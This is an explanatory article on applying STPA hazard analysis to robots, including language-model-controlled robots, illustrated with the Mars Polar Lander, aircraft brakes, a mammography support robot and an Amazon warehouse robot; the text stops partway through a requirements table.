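# System-theoretic hazard analysis (STPA) of robots controlled by language models

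## What STPA is and how a language model controls a robot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, satellites and nuclear plants. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, works out which commands would be dangerous and when, and looks for reasons a controller might send them.

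STPA suits robots controlled by a language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot) because these robots have several layers of controllers. The language model chooses the next step, a separate routine carries it out, and faster software below that drives the motors. The model only receives the information about the lower layers that the designers chose to send back to it.

### An accident without a broken part

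NASA's Mars Polar Lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. For the last part of its descent it relied on engines, which its software had to shut down when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) explains how the engines shut down too early. The legs unfolded as planned, which shook the footpads. The sensors picked up the vibration, which was within their design range, and sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required. The computer then shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander fell the rest of the way, hitting the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

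The lander's engines stopped about 40 metres above the surface, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method. False signals were expected when the legs deployed, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. This may have been because the touchdown software was not supposed to be running yet. Its programmers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor.

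This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of JPL, which managed the mission, states that other causes remain possible but that there is "little doubt" about the premature shutdown. The board kept six other explanations on its list of plausible causes, including an unsurvivable landing site and a micrometeoroid strike on the heatshield, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

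Leveson and Thomas describe several cases like this and, after most of them, ask which component failed. In the lander's case, none did. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from such cases and treats safety as a control problem. In this model, accidents happen when nothing in the system adequately enforces the limits on its behaviour that keep people and property safe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes this as a move from a "failure problem" to a "control problem". STAMP still includes component failure as one way of losing control. "Control" here covers pilots, thermostats, mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures and government regulators.

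Older methods of hazard analysis look for component failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event, such as a crash, and work back through AND and OR branches to the failures that could combine to produce it. If every failure has a known probability, the tree yields a probability for the crash. Leveson and Thomas object that both methods depend on taking the system apart. That works if the components behave the same alone as together, feedback loops play no part, and interactions can be studied two at a time. Old electromechanical machinery came close to meeting these conditions. Software does not wear out at random as a valve does, so it has no failure rate to enter in the tree. Thomas sketches how this could affect an analysis of the lander. The analysts would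 reason that the software could register a false touchdown only if three touchdown sensors failed together, put the odds of that at one in a billion, and move on to something else.

The lander supports STPA less clearly than this suggests. Thomas writes that an assessment built on failure-based methods overlooked the flaw. But according to JPL, a team of more than 50 senior experts had drawn up a fault tree for the descent before the landing, and it included a premature touchdown trigger. The team did not pursue the item because the contractor's description of the software and its testing raised no concerns, but the software did not behave as its makers intended. Listing the event did not lead anyone to notice that the specification lacked a rule forbidding the software to cut the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas argues that STPA makes such a gap much more apparent, which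 is a more modest claim than that other methods cannot reveal it.

Leveson also claims that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the causes they found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some skepticism because she invented STPA and cites presentations at STPA workshops as evidence.

### The four steps, on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using the wheel brakes of an airliner, an example small enough to follow from start to finish.

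STPA starts by defining what the analysis is meant to prevent. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or even a dissatisfied customer. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. The two are separate because designers can control the hazard but not the loss, which also depends on outside conditions. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind or how close a city is, but they can do something about the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. For the aircraft's brakes, the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground or, more narrowly, that it decelerates too little after landing. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of this hazard, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard will look for broken brakes and miss the other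 ways an aircraft can fail to stop. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as that the aircraft must decelerate within a set number of seconds after touchdown and at no less than a set rate.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. The flight crew sits above a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, which sits above the hydraulic brakes. The crew can arm the unit, disarm it, switch it off, or bypass it and brake manually. The unit can apply the brakes by itself on landing (Autobrake) and pulse them in a skid. As feedback, the unit receives wheel speeds and a signal that there is weight on the wheels, and the crew receives fault reports.

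Every controller in such a diagram has a control algorithm and a process model. The control algorithm is the procedure the controller uses to choose commands; for a pilot, it consists of training and operating rules. The process model is what the controller takes to be true of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas speak of "beliefs", which is literally right for a pilot, but in a brake computer a belief is just the value of a variable, such as landed or not landed. Feedback keeps the process model accurate. Because the algorithm relies on the process model, a sound algorithm can produce a disastrous command when the model is wrong. The lander's algorithm did so when it cut the engines, which would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

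The analyst can also use the diagram to work out which feedback a controller needs, starting from the controller's duties. For example, a brake controller that must pulse the brakes in a skid needs a process model that includes whether the vehicle is skidding, and it needs wheel speeds to keep that part of the model accurate. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal that a controller lacks the information for a decision it has to make. An arrow on the diagram means only that the design includes some path for a message. In later steps, the analyst examines whether the message arrives, whether it is true and whether the receiver acts on it.

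In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. There are four types, and Leveson and Thomas say the list is provably complete.

| Type of unsafe control action | Autobrake example | Constraint on Autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Sends no brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
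| Given | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Starts to brake too long after touchdown | Must brake within a set number of seconds |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Lets go of the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Must keep braking down to taxi speed |

The second row also includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly on landing or braking harder on one side than the other. The fourth row applies only to commands that last for a while. Switching the brake unit off has no duration, so leaving it off too long counts as a missing or late command to switch it on.

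The context in each of these entries determines whether the command is unsafe. Braking is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others, and nobody would build in a command that was dangerous in every context. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is right, while "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly takes the aircraft to be landing" is wrong because it assumes one cause and excludes the others. The analyst also may not remove an entry because a backup exists. The crew can always brake by hand, but the missing automatic command stays on the list because STPA considers the worst case, in which the backup does not help.

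### Why a controller gives the wrong command

The last step is to explain how each entry could happen. Leveson and Thomas call such an explanation a loss scenario, and there are two types.

In one family of scenarios, the controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a needed one. The controller itself may have broken down, as when the brake unit loses power during the landing roll. Its algorithm may be at fault, as when processing delays make the brake command late. Another controller may have sent it a bad instruction. Or its process model may be false. In the handbook's example, the anti-skid function works by releasing and reapplying the brakes, and the wheel-speed reading can briefly drop to zero while it does so. If the brake unit takes zero wheel speed to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it will send no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling, even though every part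 has worked as designed.

Leveson and Thomas single out a common flaw in the algorithm, in which a controller may assume that its previous command worked. They add that this matters most where no feedback shows whether it did.

In the other family of scenarios, the command is right but the result is still wrong. The brake unit may send the signal when the hydraulic pressure is too low, or after an earlier command has put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the unit. The brakes may also engage, but the aircraft keeps sliding on a film of water. A faulty valve can also apply the brakes during takeoff when no controller has commanded braking.

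Thomas has since divided each family in two, according to where in the control loop the problem arises. A controller may issue an unsafe command despite correct feedback, or after receiving feedback that misrepresented the situation. A safe command may be lost or altered on its way to the machinery, or the machinery may do the wrong thing regardless of the command. He wants the analyst to consider all four possibilities and ask, for each, what a fault could cause and what could happen with everything working properly.

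Feedback takes up much of this step. It can fail in many ways, which come down to roughly four:

- It is absent. The design never included the sensor, or the signal does not get through. A controller may then fall back on a default value, so that silence counts as an answer.
- It is late. A filter that smooths the wheel-speed signal also delays it, and by the time the value arrives it describes the past.
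- It is inaccurate. The sensor may have drifted or broken. It may also be working perfectly and measuring the wrong thing: a locked wheel on a moving aircraft really does have zero speed.
- It is misread. The right signal arrives, and the controller ignores it, or updates its process model wrongly.

Leveson and Thomas give an example of the first kind from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The brake pedals in a flight simulator there kept breaking, although the same pedals held in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator software left out the dip. Without that cue, the pilots kept pressing the pedals, longer and harder than they needed to. Buying stronger pedals or reprimanding the pilots would not have restored the missing cue.

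A more serious case resembles the handbook's brake scenario, in which the unit fails to detect touchdown because the wheels are skimming over water or because a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, with a tailwind and about 20 knots of extra speed. Its right wheels touched down 770 metres from the runway threshold and its left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The software kept the thrust reversers locked until the landing gear on both sides had compressed. It also held back the ground spoilers, the panels that kill the wing's lift, until either that happened or the wheels on both sides were spinning fast enough. The crew could not override the software. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit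 an embankment, and two people died. Investigators found that the aircraft had been in serviceable condition. The reversers were locked because opening one in flight is extremely dangerous, and the crew's speed and the weather played a large part in the accident. But for those nine seconds the aircraft's process model treated it as still in flight, although its right wheels were on the runway.

### The layers of a language-model robot

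The control structure of a robot that works from spoken or written requests usually looks like the brake diagram, with more levels. The user states a task. A planner, which is a language model or a model that also takes in images, turns the task into a sequence of steps. Each step calls a skill, which is a routine or learned policy that does one thing, such as picking up a cup. The skill sends targets to a motion controller, which drives the joints. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar cycle in which models select actions, controllers compute commands from them, actuators move the body, and new observations inform the next decision.

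The paces below are rough orders of magnitude, and individual robots depart from them.

| Level | Sends down | Gets back from below | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A task, a correction, a stop | Speech or text from the planner, and what the user can see | Once in minutes |
| Planner | The name of a skill and its object ("pick up the cup") | A success signal, sometimes images or a description | One decision in a second to several seconds |
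| Skill | Target positions for the arm and gripper | Camera images, joint positions, sometimes force or touch | A few to some tens of times a second |
| Motion controller | Torques or currents for the motors | Joint angles, speeds, motor loads | Hundreds to about a thousand times a second |
| Physical robot | Forces on objects | Contact, weight, resistance | Continuous |

Each level going up works more slowly and with less detail. The motion controller handles thousands of numbers in the time the planner takes over one decision, and nobody would want to pour them all into a language model. So every boundary between levels is a place where a designer has decided what to throw away. (What particular planners receive from their skills differs a good deal from one system to another.)

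A cup that slips from a gripper at counter height hits the floor in just over 0.4 seconds. A planner that needs two seconds for a decision cannot react in time, so the cup will break unless the skill detects the slip and tightens the grip. Gao and colleagues accept that slow planning and fast contact correction can coexist, provided their outputs stay consistent. One way to hide the delay is to let the robot keep moving while the model computes its next decision, but they point out that someone must then decide when a new observation should override the actions already under way.

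The running example is a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. The gripper may close without securing the cup, so a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding it. The cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement, and telling these apart requires evidence from the components involved. The robot could also perform every washing movement correctly and leave the cup dirty, so the cup's cleanliness has to be checked separately.

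In STPA's terms, the planner is a controller, the skill is what it controls, and the success signal is feedback. The control algorithm is the trained network together with its instructions. The process model is harder to locate. An aircraft's brake computer has a variable for "landed", whereas a language model has the text and images in its input, plus expectations from training about how such tasks normally go. If the skill reports success whenever its motion finishes, the planner's input will indicate that the cup is in the gripper even if the grasp failed, and the planner will next command the robot to carry the cup to the sink. Leveson and Thomas single out this flaw, in which a controller assumes its last command was carried out. The error does little damage when the gripper is empty, but it could do a lot when the gripper has only a partial hold on a pan of hot oil.

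Researchers on robot manipulation describe safety in a way close to STAMP, but in their own terms. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort safety measures by whether they act on the plan, on the policy that generates the movements, or on the execution. They argue that safety in long tasks emerges from the whole system and cannot belong to a single module. A robot can look competent at every step while the risk builds up unseen, because misidentifying an object early on may have no effect until the robot touches it several steps later. Making one layer safer therefore does not guarantee a safer robot. An STPA analyst would agree, and would look for the message that could have alerted the planner to the early mistake.

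Some robots have fewer control layers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motion. It can replace both the planner and the skills, or serve as the skill under a separate planner. The motion controller usually stays in place beneath it. When a VLA replaces both the planner and the skills, there is no longer a separate "pick up the cup" command sent from one to the other. The analyst can still list the ways in which the network's motion targets could be unsafe, but has no intermediate command to check against the four types of unsafe control action and no success signal to verify, unless the designers make the network output them.

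### What STPA does not provide

STPA produces no accident probabilities. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength. Aviation guidance contains requirements such as a total loss of wheel braking on fewer than five in ten million flights, which in their view made sense when brakes were nearly all hardware with known failure rates, and which nobody can show to hold once software is involved. They add that people are very bad at guessing the likelihood of unusual events. One of their examples is the maker of a lithium-ion aircraft battery who expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours; two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. (That was hardware, so the trouble with such numbers is not only a matter of software.)

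STPA produces a list of scenarios, each linked to the losses it could cause. The analyst can rank them by the severity of those losses, but the method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Critics may call this subjective. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that expert judgement may be the best option when data are sparse and the harm is severe, since quantitative methods can break down for unprecedented events. This argument is stronger for frontier AI than for a kitchen robot. A laboratory can measure in an afternoon how often a gripper misses a cup, and it would be odd to ignore that rate when deciding whether to sell the robot. STPA can help the laboratory choose which events to count.

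STPA also lacks a proof of completeness. The four types of unsafe control action cover every way a given command can go wrong, but the list of commands comes from the analyst's diagram, which may be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas accept this at the start, and let an analysis begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process and add the rest later. The procedure also makes up for some mistakes. If the analyst draws a command as feedback, the third step will miss it, but the analyst will find the same scenarios in the fourth step when looking for missing or late feedback. If the analyst leaves out a controller altogether, however, nothing in the procedure guarantees that anyone will notice.

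The diagram also doesn't normally show which parts are physically close, or how heat or vibration travels between them. This omission matters for the lander because its legs shook its sensors through the structure of the spacecraft, along a path that was neither a command nor feedback. Thomas instead infers the vibration from a scenario in which the lander is in the air, the touchdown signal is on and the sensor is working properly. In that scenario, there must be a vibration above the sensor's threshold, so the engineers have to ask what could shake a footpad during the descent. To answer, they still need someone who knows that the legs can shake it.

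Thomas designed this more formal version of the fourth step partly because practitioners found the old one ad hoc. In companion slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), he reports that over eight years of trials the new version has always found cases that had previously been missed, and that its structure could allow mathematical proofs about how fully the scenarios cover the possibilities. Such a proof would apply only to the control structure as drawn, so the analyst still has to check the drawing against the robot and with the people who built it.

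## A mammography support robot and earlier care robots

MammoBot is a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. Researchers at the University of York are developing it for people who lack the strength to hold the required postures, including many wheelchair users. Radiographers cannot hold patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers have tried the current prototype on a weighted mannequin and on a member of their own team. In late 2025, the University of York (2025) announced a grant of more than £300,000 to refine the robot and move towards clinical evaluation.

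In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards at this early stage. They applied STPA to the people involved. For the technical and procedural steps they used SHARD, a method for identifying how each step could deviate from what the designers intended.

### The robot and its workflow

MammoBot estimates the patient's posture with thermal cameras, which the team chose over ordinary ones for privacy. The estimate sets the target positions for the robot's arms, and force sensors at the robot's wrists adjust how firmly the arms push. The radiographer approves each planned movement, makes small corrections by remote control and triggers the X-ray. The patient or the radiographer can halt the robot's arms by saying "stop", and a separate emergency stop disables the motors.

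Before looking for hazards, the team drew a flow chart of the session. Radiographers, radiologists and roboticists worked on it, and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, explained what positioning is like for people with limited mobility. The chart has eight actions, from start-up to releasing the patient, and ten checks between them, such as whether the system has detected a valid posture. The team also wrote 19 requirements for the robot.

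The flow chart shows the order of events and who performs them, but the study has no control structure. This omission matters most for the patient, who can command a stop but is also what the arms hold and move. Stefanakos and colleagues list moving involuntarily during the exposure and failing to report discomfort among the patient's "unsafe control actions". But a muscle spasm isn't a command, and a complaint of pain is feedback to the radiographer. The mislabelling does limited harm, since both problems are listed with a remedy. To draw a control structure, however, the team would have had to decide which controller needs to receive the complaint, and by what route.

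### Two methods with similar questions

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is adapted from HAZOP, a procedure from the chemical industry in which a team applies a set of guide words to a diagram of the plant. SHARD's five guide words closely resemble STPA's types of unsafe control action.

| SHARD guide word | MammoBot's X-ray step | Nearest type in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No exposure when the radiographer needs one | Not given |
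| Commission | An accidental exposure | Given |
| Early | An exposure before the patient and arms are still | Given too early |
| Late | An exposure after the patient has begun to tire | Given too late |
| Value | An exposure with the wrong settings | Given, with the wrong content |

The methods differ more in where the analyst asks these questions and in what happens next. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) distinguishes them by their diagrams, which are flow diagrams in HAZOP and control structures in STPA. Guiochet (2016) writes in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* that HAZOP–UML, a HAZOP variant for robots, is only meant to find hazards, while STPA traces the chain from cause to consequence.

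The MammoBot team recorded 77 deviations across the 18 actions and checks with SHARD, and rated 33 of them as high hazards. With STPA, they recorded 35 unsafe control actions, rated 19 of them as high hazards, and also recorded seven errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much. All 35 unsafe control actions are the radiographer's or the patient's. The radiographer's errors tend to involve timing, attention and reading the display, and the patient's involve movement, misunderstanding and difficulty communicating.

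The division between machine and human hazards isn't strict, because the SHARD table also contains human errors, including an operator's mis-click that starts the arms and a rushed confirmation that the patient is all right. Both analyses also cover failures of the stop command. The patient may be unable to ask for a stop (STPA), or the speech recogniser may miss the request (SHARD). Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that combining the methods revealed hazards that either alone would probably have left obscure. That may be true, but the study cannot show it because they didn't run either method alone on the whole session.

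### From an early X-ray to a lock

In the early exposure case, the radiographer triggers the X-ray before the patient's posture has settled, and the patient may receive radiation for an unusable image. The STPA table lists the cause as a rushed workflow and the recommended design change as blocking the exposure until the posture is stable.

The original version required the robot to maintain the posture and notify the radiographer of deviations, which left the decision to someone who might be in a hurry. The revised version allows the system to enable the X-ray only once it has confirmed that the posture is stable, the arms are motionless and the patient is ready, all at the same time. One new requirement adds the patient's assent and the radiographer's confirmation to these conditions, and another sets a minimum wait after any change of posture.

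"Rushed workflow" is a thin explanation by the standards of the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst following the handbook would ask what the radiographer believed the patient's posture was and what the screen showed at that moment. The SHARD table fills part of the gap by listing technical causes for the same early exposure: a failed interlock, a wrong readiness signal, or software that skips the check. Together, the two entries make a proper loss scenario, in which a hurried radiographer presses the button and a false readiness signal allows the exposure.

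The lock also makes the posture estimate more important, because a wrong estimate, which could already send the arms to the wrong place, could now release the X-ray too. The SHARD table lists several ways the estimate could go wrong, including a blocked view and drifting calibration. Stefanakos and colleagues accept that their remedies depend on reliable sensing, and they present the requirements as material for later testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe.

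The team tightened the 19 original requirements and added eight. They credit 13 of the resulting 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. Six of the seven from STPA alone concern communication between the robot and the people around it. For example, the display must show when a posture estimate is still provisional and who is responsible for moving to the next stage.

One of the added requirements shows why the robot's own commands should be analyzed in the same way. After a fault, an interruption or an abandoned session, the arms must move to a safe posture with low force and low rigidity. This requirement applies whether or not the patient can sit up unaided, yet the SHARD table rates releasing a patient who still relies on the arms for support as a high hazard. In an STPA of the robot's controller, analysts would treat "go slack" as a command and identify when giving it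 is dangerous, an obvious case being when a patient is leaning on the arms.

### The dressing robot

Using STPA only for the people goes back at least to a study of a robot that helps users put on jackets, shoes and surgical gowns. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) applied SHARD to a flow chart of the robot's actions and STPA to the user's actions. They listed 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. In *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) took the same approach to user errors with a robot that fetches medicine.

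Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used SHARD to find problems such as snagged garments, unclear sensor readings and delays while the robot talks. They thought SHARD was good for following the software but treated people superficially, so they tried STPA to see whether it would reveal more. They found that users could lose their balance, get tangled in the garment, block the arms or change their minds partway through.

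They also found gaps in the combined results. The methods might not fully cover the timing of joint actions. The analysis covered how a visitor might distract or injure the user, but not how the robot might injure the visitor or a pet. It also missed harm that builds up over months, such as a user becoming dependent on too much help. They suggested adding a guide word such as "periodically" to SHARD to catch this kind of harm.

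These results don't show which method is better, because SHARD was applied to the robot and STPA to the user. One researcher carried out both analyses and another then assessed them, which helps to keep the assessment independent but doesn't make the methods comparable. The totals aren't comparable either, because applying five guide words to 20 steps produces about a hundred entries almost automatically, while the list of user errors was only meant to be long enough to explore the idea.

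A fairer comparison would give both methods the same system and different analysts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a similar comparison of STPA, fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students at random into three groups and had them analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. At least for beginners, this supports Leveson's claim that STPA finds more, but not her claim that it does so at lower cost. The experiment didn't include SHARD, so it doesn't show whether STPA or SHARD would find more on a care robot.

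In *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) call STPA methodologically strong. However, they built their own procedure on HAZOP and a form of FMEA because STPA requires more modelling, information, expertise and time.

Restricting STPA to the users saves some of that effort, but the method doesn't require this restriction. For example, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* covers unsafe control actions by both the diagnostic software and the clinician.

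### A stop that hides a fault

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analyses a factory robot, a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base that works beside a person without a fence. It includes the kind of diagram that the MammoBot study lacks. In the diagram, the human operator is a controller with a process model of the robot's automation, and the robot has a model of the operator's behaviour.

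The base has three modes. It drives itself between tasks, stands still while the operator guides the arm by hand to pick something up, or follows the operator sideways during drilling, when the operator has their back to it. A safety stop halts the base if it comes too close to someone. Adriaensen and colleagues noticed that a base halted by the safety stop looks the same as one standing still for a pick-up. The operator therefore cannot tell that the base is in the wrong mode, or that its position signal is wrong, until the stop is released and the base moves again.

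They propose an indicator at the handles, where the operator stands, and suggest locking the arm during a safety stop so that the stop feels different from a pick-up. They analyzed only the module that steers and drives the base, and estimate that a full analysis would take substantial time and staff. They still found a fault in the feedback that could easily have been left off a list of the operator's mistakes, because the operator has done nothing wrong.

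### Fixed steps and trained operators

All of these analyses start from a list of actions or commands that analysts could write down beforehand. MammoBot's session has 18 actions and checks, the dressing task has 20 steps, and the factory robot's base takes a handful of steering, driving and stopping commands in three modes. A robot with a language model as its planner may also have a fixed list of skills, but the planner chooses their order and the objects to apply them to after the user has spoken. An analyst can still ask when "open the gripper" would be unsafe, but no flow chart lists the situations in which the planner might command it.

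The lock on MammoBot's X-ray works because its designers know which conditions make an exposure safe, but whether a robot can safely put an object down depends on the object and what is underneath it. Designers could still lock the few skills that are dangerous almost anywhere, such as turning on a hob. Benali and Caleb-Solly accept that developers cannot cover every situation in advance, and want the robot to ask for help when it is stuck. In their medicine example, the robot asks when it finds several boxes where it expected one. This only helps if the robot detects that something is unclear.

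The hospital and the factory also have trained operators, but not everyone the robots touch is trained. A patient may meet MammoBot once every three years, and Delgado Bellamy and colleagues object that industrial safety rules normally rely on users being trained. They also warn that an emergency stop, which such rules often recommend, could itself hurt someone whom the robot is helping to balance. MammoBot's radiographer, however, knows what a settled posture looks like and decides whether the session can go on. In a kitchen, the only person available may be the one who asked for the cup, and they may have left the room. The planner then has to judge whether the last step worked, without a radiographer's ability to look away from the screen and check the patient directly.

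## Amazon's warehouse robot with learned perception

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to recognise people. Gianpiero Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026 as a proposal still in development. The robot has no language model, but its perception is learned. People near warehouse robots are often looking at something else, and nobody in the warehouse can directly see when the robot's perception is wrong.

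The robot carries shelving pods or single items between storage and picking stations, day and night, at up to 2 metres a second. A laser scanner (lidar) sweeps its surroundings 30 times a second, and a depth camera faces forward. A neural network combines their data to detect nearby objects, while mapping software estimates the robot's position. Negri argues that the usual machine-safety standards assume engineers can specify behaviour in advance, list the possible faults and validate the machine once. Negri thinks none of these assumptions holds for learned systems in fleets of a million or more robots.

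### The baseline and its hazards

The control structure has three levels. At the top, a human operator sends missions and settings and receives periodic logs. In the middle, a navigation controller combines perception, a path planner, a motion controller that drives, slows and stops the robot, and a simple proximity check. This check can only leave the robot running normally or trigger an emergency stop. The physical robot is at the bottom.

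Negri deliberately made this baseline minimal, assuming that it cannot detect unfamiliar inputs or gradual drift, slow down in proportion to risk, show the operator how well perception is working, or guarantee that a safety command arrives. The supervisor Negri later proposes supplies these functions, so the analysis was almost certain to support adding it. The useful part of the analysis is how Negri connects each missing function to an accident.

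The three losses are injury or death, damage to the warehouse, and downtime. Each of the three hazards has its own safety constraint.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touches a worker or comes too close | Injury or death | Stay further from people than the braking distance |
| The robot moves at speed near people | Injury or death | At most 1 m/s within 2 m of a person, and 0.5 m/s within 1 m |
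| The robot is in a restricted zone or cannot move | Injury, damage or downtime | Stay out of restricted zones, and always be able to move in normal operation |

The last row combines two problems that can need opposite remedies. Stopping a robot keeps it out of a restricted zone but may block the work. Listing the two problems as separate hazards would have made this conflict easier to see.

Negri lists nine unsafe control actions, six of them by the motion controller. The controller may fail to stop for a person within braking distance, or stop too late. It may stay stopped for a misclassified object when nobody is there. Near a person, it may not slow down, or may slow only to 1.5 metres a second where the limit is 1. The path planner may fail to change the route when an outdated map leads into a restricted zone.

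The motion controller may also restart the robot too soon. In Negri's example, the network's confidence recovers and the robot sets off while a person is still 0.8 metres away. The confidence score describes the network's output, so a higher score doesn't show that the person has left. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the supervisor stays in a "safe-return" mode after braking and sends the robot to a fixed inspection site instead of resuming its task. This would cause more downtime in a warehouse, but a recovered score could not restart the task.

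The other two entries concern perception, which may update its picture of the surroundings too late or give a false picture with high confidence. Negri thinks a traditional FMEA would barely capture these problems. In STPA, though, the picture is feedback to the motion controller, so a late or false picture is a cause of a missing stop rather than a command. Negri's scenarios partly reflect this, since three of them link a false picture to a missing stop.

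### Accidents in which every part works

Negri describes nine loss scenarios, most of which involve a flawed process model rather than a hardware failure. Their figures are best read as illustrations, because they rely on an assumed baseline and Negri gives no measurements to support them.

In one scenario, workers wear yellow vests that were absent from the network's training data. The sensors work and the network runs as designed, but it misclassifies the workers with high confidence, so the motion controller doesn't command a stop. A rule such as "slow down when confidence is low" would not help. The problem would also be easy to miss, because a manager who introduced bright vests to make workers more visible would expect them to reduce the risk. The separate proximity check might still stop the robot if it reacts to any nearby object, but STPA assumes the worst case.

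Another scenario starts when the lighting changes from a neutral white of 4,000 kelvin to a bluer 5,500 kelvin. Over three months, the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, which more than quadruples its error rate, but no alarm sounds. Negri's operating conditions specify the brightness of the lighting but not its colour, so the robot could remain within its approved conditions throughout. The lidar can also deteriorate without an alarm. In Negri's example, its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 35 to 18 decibels, about a fiftyfold fall in power terms.

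Gao and colleagues recommend recording, for each hazard, the signals that would let someone observe it. The baseline has no such signals for the vests or the lighting.

Adding robots can create a hazard even if each one works properly. In one of Negri's scenarios, a system designed for 20 robots has to run 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Negri calls this emergent behaviour but doesn't explain the mechanism. The robots compute on board and don't depend on the cloud for safety, so the cause could be a crowded radio channel or the extra work of tracking more moving objects. Each cause would need a different remedy. In a similar scenario, 15 people and eight other robots bring the total delay to 116 milliseconds, although each component stays within its specification.

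A person or program also has to decide to run 50 robots. Negri's operating conditions allow at most 40 in a zone, so putting all 50 in the same zone would exceed the limit. An STPA analyst would treat adding a robot as a command and ask what the person or program issuing it knows about delays. The control structure doesn't show who makes this decision, although Negri lists integration with fleet management systems as a next step.

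At the robot's top speed, distance is delay multiplied by 2 metres a second. The table compares each delay with the normal 22 milliseconds.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Distance at 2 m/s | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 ms | Normal operation | 4.4 cm | None |
| 100 ms | Negri's limit for 95% of stop commands | 20 cm | 15.6 cm |
| 116 ms | 15 people and eight other robots | 23.2 cm | 18.8 cm |
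| 150 ms | Negri's example of a late stop | 30 cm | 25.6 cm |
| 180 ms | 50 robots in a system designed for 20 | 36 cm | 31.6 cm |

The robot covers this extra distance before it starts to brake, so all of it adds to the stopping distance. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second would close the gap by another 24 centimetres in the additional 158 milliseconds. (Where a language-model planner takes seconds to react, the same calculation gives metres.)

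In the last case, radio interference destroys an emergency stop message and the robot keeps driving. The baseline uses UDP, a network protocol that doesn't confirm delivery to the sender. The robot's watchdog, a timer that reacts when expected messages stop coming, doesn't trip, perhaps because other messages are still getting through. Negri attributes the accident to the lack of an acknowledgement, which left the robot unable to detect the lost command. However, acknowledgements would let the sender, not the robot, detect the loss and try again. The robot can detect a loss only if a message is due at a certain time.

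### From missing feedback to requirements

Negri derives eight safety requirements from the analysis. Four of them supply information that the baseline lacks.

| Missing information | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whether a safety command arrived | Acknowledgement within 10 ms, up to three repeats, and delivery within 50 ms |
| Whether inputs are unfamiliar, drifting or degraded | Slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 seconds of such a problem |
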